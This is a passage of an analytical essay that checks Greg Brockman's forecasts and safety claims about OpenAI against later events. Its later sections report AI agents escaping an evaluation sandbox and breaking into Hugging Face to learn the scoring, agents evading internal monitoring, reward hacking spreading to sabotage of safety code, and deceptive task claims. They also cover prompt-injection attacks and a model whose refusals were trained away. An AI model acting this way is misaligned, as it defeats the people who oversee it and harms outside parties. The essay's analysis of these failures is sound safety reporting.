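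Brockman expected that agents would need to build their own tools to solve the hardest open problems, and that they would keep those tools in a growing library. Alessio Fanelli had just tried a small version of this by asking GPT-5 to build tools that would make it a better coding agent. It built them, but then did most of the tasks without using them. Brockman attributed this to training, saying that a model that has practised with only one set of tools has not learned to pick up new ones. Half a year later, Codex was writing and using internal tools for Lopopolo's team. But the engineers usually worked out which capability was missing, so the agents were doing only part of what Brockman had in mind.

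The other requirement was far more computation for each problem. OpenAI was building data centres in Abilene, Texas, and Brockman asked Collison to imagine an entire data centre devoted to a single mathematical problem or a specific cancer. The cancer research might also need a robotic laboratory to produce experimental results.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

Collison raised a common criticism, that AI had not come up with a single new advance in mathematics or science. "Just wait," Brockman said. Collison then asked about the Millennium Prize problems, seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Brockman said there was "no question" that AI would solve one, and guessed that it would take two to five years, which meant between mid-2027 and mid-2030. In August, he told Latent Space that OpenAI's models had not yet proved an unproven theorem.

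He turned out to be too cautious. On 8 September 2026, less than 15 months after the Cheeky Pint episode, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that, under a smooth outside force, the equations can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 100 years of agent time. Brockman's talk of pointing a data centre at one problem seems to describe the method fairly well.

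Credit for the result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. The dispute affects how much of the idea can be credited to the agents, but it barely affects the forecast. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it the next day. So even without the Navier–Stokes result, AI was about seven months ahead of Brockman's earliest date.

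Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". AI seems to have reached the level OpenAI calls innovators, at least in mathematics. It is much less clear that it has done so in laboratory science, because an agent there can't check its ideas just by thinking for longer.

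### How close is AGI?

By contrast, Brockman appears to have predicted AGI itself too early. Collison recalled asking him in 2017 how far away it was and hearing "two or three years", which would have meant 2020 at the latest. Brockman did not remember saying it, and joked that he didn't see a recording. He said that AI had turned out differently from what people pictured, and better, which may well be true but doesn't make the predicted date correct.

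In April 2026, Brockman told Kantrowitz that he was "70-80% there" on his own definition of AGI. He expected AGI within a couple of years, meaning AI that could handle almost any intellectual task done on a computer but would still have odd weaknesses. At the Sequoia event he said about 80%. These percentages have no defined scale, and he conceded that where to draw the line was more of a "vibe" than science. The Millennium Prize forecast was much more useful because anyone could later check it.

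OpenAI's goals for automated research, in which AI systems choose, run and interpret much of the work themselves, have dates but leave room for interpretation. On a livestream in October 2025, the company announced that it aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). According to The Information, Pachocki gave the second date as March 2028 on the same livestream. He distinguishes the two by how long the system can work mostly alone and how specific its instructions have to be. An intern-level system might test a researcher's particular idea for improving a model, but it couldn't work from an instruction as general as "make the model better".

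Brockman told Kantrowitz that the full version of automated research would do everything one of OpenAI's research scientists does, from start to finish. He still expected people to manage it, much as a senior researcher reviews a junior one's work before it goes too far in the wrong direction. He also said that AI was in an "early phase of takeoff", meaning that it was improving faster partly because AI was helping to build it.

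On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that the company defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the goal. The company said that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

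That is a lot of delegation, but the number measures effort rather than results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise says it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents might spend two of those three days on experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Some of these would be valuable, but research as a whole would not go four times as fast.

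Google DeepMind's statements show how uncertain the speed-up is. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that the lab had found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually good score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But in late November, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

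The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they may not directly contradict each other. DeepMind based its October finding on an internal index of capability that had risen at a steady rate. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be contributing a great deal just to keep that rate from falling. But this would still be a weaker effect than the takeoff Brockman described, in which progress speeds up.

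## What he said about safety, and how it held up

On Latent Space, Brockman spoke about safety mainly when swyx asked about OpenAI's agent robustness team. He said OpenAI relies on "defense in depth", meaning several safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster. As people trust agents with more responsibility, he said, OpenAI has to increase the agents' safety and security "in lockstep".

### Safeguards in layers

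The innermost layer is the instruction hierarchy, a trained ranking of whose instructions a model should trust. Brockman said on Latent Space that the system's messages come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Suppose a developer sets up a maths tutor and tells it not to give away answers. If a student types "ignore previous instructions" and asks for the solution, the model should follow the developer and offer a hint.

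OpenAI researchers published the technique in April 2024. In a blog post titled *23rd April 2024*, Willison (2024) noted that the researchers did not want models to refuse every instruction in untrusted text, because some are harmless. The model has to judge whether a lower-ranking instruction conflicts with a higher one.

The other layers sit outside the model. Brockman wanted agents to do much of their work in a remote sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where they can't disturb the user's files. If an agent asked to run something on the user's computer, the user could approve just that action or give the agent full access, and could audit its work afterwards. Training only makes a model more likely to behave well, but Brockman said that if a sandboxed model can't reach a piece of data, there are "full guarantees around what's possible".

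Those guarantees depend on how secure the sandbox is. Someone who manages 100 agents is also unlikely to read every approval request carefully.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Brockman compared protecting a model from malicious instructions to preventing SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website asks for a visitor's name and pastes the answer straight into a command, the visitor can type SQL instead and make the database reveal or delete its records. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command in advance with a blank for the name, and the database treats anything in the blank as data.

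A language model has no such blank. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts what comes next. Labels can show where each part came from, but only training makes the model take them into account. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions into text that the model will read. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve the applicant for interview.

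David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, four months after Brockman's interview. He worries that developers will expect a complete fix like the one for databases, when there may never be one. He would rather treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning something with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing. He also likes the rule that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading email from strangers could not then send money.

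OpenAI has since said much the same. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser, it wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It had used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the browser's agent. One attack was an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks it had found.

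The hierarchy itself can still improve a lot. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) trained a version of GPT-5 mini on very simple conflicts, such as one message saying to answer only "yes" or "no" and a lower-ranking message trying to get a different answer. A short program can check the result, which avoids the mistakes an AI judge might make. The model's score on conflicts between developers and users rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but its score on those between the system and developers stayed at 0.86. It also became slightly less appealing to chat with, winning 66% of comparisons with o1, down from 71%.

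In that work, OpenAI ranks tool output below all three levels Brockman named. This level matters most for prompt injection because web pages and emails usually reach an agent through tools.

High scores are less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. If an injection works 1% of the time and an attacker sends 100 independent variants, the chance that at least one works is 63%. OpenAI therefore recommended limiting the damage a successful attack can do, in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). An email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, it now either asks the user first or blocks the transfer.

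So Brockman's analogy was misleading about how strong the innermost layer could be. But he also said that resistance at that level is "not where you stop", and his case for sandboxes and approvals is close to David C's advice.

### The Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. Brockman called it a north star. He said OpenAI's models don't always follow it, but it shows outsiders what the company intended, so they can tell a mistake from a policy. He said the gap between the spec and actual behaviour was constantly shrinking, though he gave no measurements.

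That wording assumes that the document points to a particular behaviour in each case. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling their board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. The model has to choose between doing as the user asks and protecting the business from a bad decision.

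The researchers, several of them at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, gave the requests to twelve models. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. If three of OpenAI's five models score 1 and the other two score 5, the standard deviation is about 2, above the cut-off of 1.5 for high disagreement. Three AI judges then read the Model Spec and decided by majority vote whether each answer from OpenAI's models complied.

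On 1.1% of randomly sampled requests, all five OpenAI models broke the spec's rules. That rose to 5.1% for requests where the models disagreed strongly. When five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them, and Zhang and colleagues found principles that contradict each other in such cases. On another 17.9% of the high-disagreement requests, all five models followed the rules despite answering very differently, so the spec gave little guidance about which answer was best.

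These requests were deliberately hard, and the models were older than GPT-5, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they read the same wording differently. That is also a problem for Brockman's claim, because nobody can measure the gap precisely if careful readers disagree about what the wording means.

OpenAI reorganised the document in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which set out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets. The company dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. Having fewer detailed rules should reduce direct contradictions between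 them, but broad values can also conflict, and it may be even harder to tell whether a particular answer complies with them.

### Do trained values generalise?

Alessio Fanelli asked Brockman what happens when reinforcement learning rewards something people don't want. His example was code that catches errors so that a program keeps running. A model may learn to overuse such code because it makes the program appear to work while hiding a fault.

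Brockman replied that OpenAI can use rewards to discourage a particular habit, but doesn't need to do this for every preference. He said a model trained on some preferences and values generalises to others. He conceded that this generalisation is sometimes weaker than people would like, but said OpenAI had seen it consistently across generations of models.

OpenAI's later work on the instruction hierarchy supports him. OpenAI trained a model on simple conflicts between instructions, where a program could check the answers, and the model also got better at resisting prompt injections in realistic tasks.

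But bad habits can generalise as well. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information on how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with passing those tasks, including by trying to sabotage code for AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways.

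The researchers had set up the conditions for cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. Fanelli's question was still a good one, because the experiment shows that a model generalises from what the scoring rewards, which may differ from what its developers meant to teach. Brockman described the benefit of this generalisation but not the risk.

The risk was relevant to GPT-5. When the model launched, OpenAI wrote that reasoning models may learn to lie about having completed a task because this can earn a high reward. METR, which tested GPT-5 before release, used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not hiding its abilities. Cheating on tests is narrower than the misbehaviour Anthropic found, but that misbehaviour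 grew out of it.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-5

The Latent Space interview did not cover biological risk, deception or outside testing, although OpenAI had published material on all three the week before. swyx praised the GPT-5 model card, the document that describes the model and its testing, but asked only about its description of the router.

OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that it was treating GPT-5's reasoning model as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It defines High capability in biology as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and called the decision precautionary. Its safeguards included training the model to withhold harmful content, always-on automatic filters, and monitors that check the model's reasoning. These safeguards would have been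 a better example of defence in depth for Brockman to use than SQL injection.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to handle risky questions differently. Earlier models were trained mainly to either comply with a request or refuse it. This works badly in a field like virology, where a general answer may be harmless but a detailed one dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that instead rewards answers for being helpful, including indirectly by suggesting something safer, and penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on questions with both good and bad uses, and its remaining failures were less severe.

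OpenAI also measured deception, such as pretending to have finished a task. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, the rate fell from 4.8% of o3's responses to 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses. When researchers removed the images from questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. These are big improvements, but a 2.1% rate still means about 21,000 deceptive responses per million reasoning responses.

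Most of these figures are OpenAI's own, but it reported 5,000 hours of adversarial testing with outside partners, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

### The case for open models

OpenAI can monitor GPT-5 and block harmful requests because the model runs on its servers. It loses that control with gpt-oss, which anyone can download and alter. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger gpt-oss model. They assumed the attacker had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

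OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. It then trained the model further in biology, with access to web search, and separately in cybersecurity. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI rated o3 below High capability, and its internal safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss didn't reach that level either, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). METR had input into the assessment and later released a summary of it, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

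This was a serious test, because the team attacked its own model with OpenAI's best training methods. The comparison with other open models is less clear. On most biology tests, one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. But the team did not retrain those models to be dangerous, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was. The reasoning could also justify a long series of releases that together add a lot of danger, because each lab would only have to show that its model is little more dangerous than the best one already available.

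OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss safer by removing knowledge also had little visible effect. The company roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in pretraining, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that cut.

When swyx noted that many open models were coming from China and asked why American ones mattered, Brockman said that people who build on OpenAI's open models come to depend on the company for improvements, which is good for its business and for the country. He wanted a whole American "tech stack", from chips to models, and said the models would reflect American values. But anyone who downloads gpt-oss can train it to follow different values, as Wallace and colleagues had just shown by removing its refusals.

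In fairness to Brockman, the hosts make a show for engineers and asked what engineers wanted to know. He answered their questions about robustness and the Model Spec, and OpenAI had already published its risk assessments. The omission matters more for open models, because he was explaining why they were a good idea and mentioned only the benefits.

The guests on the OpenAI Podcast in September also discussed oversight in practical terms. In the extracts that Latent Space published, they described how OpenAI's Codex review tool checks whether a proposed change matches its author's intent and traces its effects on other parts of the code. Staff were upset when the tool broke because they felt they had lost a "safety net". The tool is useful for catching bugs, but a reviewer built on the same kind of model as the coding agent could share some of its blind spots.

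### The Hugging Face break-in

GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, according to the company's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Safeguards and capability seem to have advanced in lockstep, as Brockman had promised, at least in products. The failure that summer happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

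In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. This resembles the cheating METR had found in GPT-5 a year earlier, but the consequences were much more serious.

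Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, challenged Brockman about it that September. OpenAI had talked publicly in February about preparing for models with strong hacking abilities, and Thompson asked why it had not used one to test whether its own sandbox was secure.

Brockman told Stratechery that the evaluation had a sandbox and that the AI had been "very creative" in getting out. Early in the year, some of OpenAI's best engineers had also designed a new sandbox from first principles, to be as secure as possible on cloud infrastructure. He didn't say whether the evaluation had used it. He accepted that OpenAI could perhaps have started a wider security effort a couple of months sooner, but said the models available then were much less capable and would have made much less progress.

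This last argument is a weak defence of the sandbox. The agents in July were capable enough to find a way out, so similar agents, working with permission and under supervision, might well have found it first. Brockman's argument is more convincing for OpenAI's other systems, because a stronger model would presumably find more flaws in them. By the time of the interview, the company had used its newest model, Astra, to look for flaws and had assigned a quarter of its production engineers to security.

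Brockman also said that safety, security and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development", whereas a year earlier he had said that the bottleneck was always compute. He said OpenAI had standards for safety, security and alignment and wanted all three to advance along with capability. If OpenAI does hold back a capable model until it meets those standards, that would be a stronger form of lockstep than he described in 2025.

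OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents still had basic gaps. METR tested it for three weeks and reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that an agent could avoid it in several ways. When the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, so the auditing Brockman had recommended to developers was missing there. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra.

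California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Brockman said OpenAI began preparing for such models in the first quarter of the year, which suggests that the company foresaw the capability, though not necessarily this attack.
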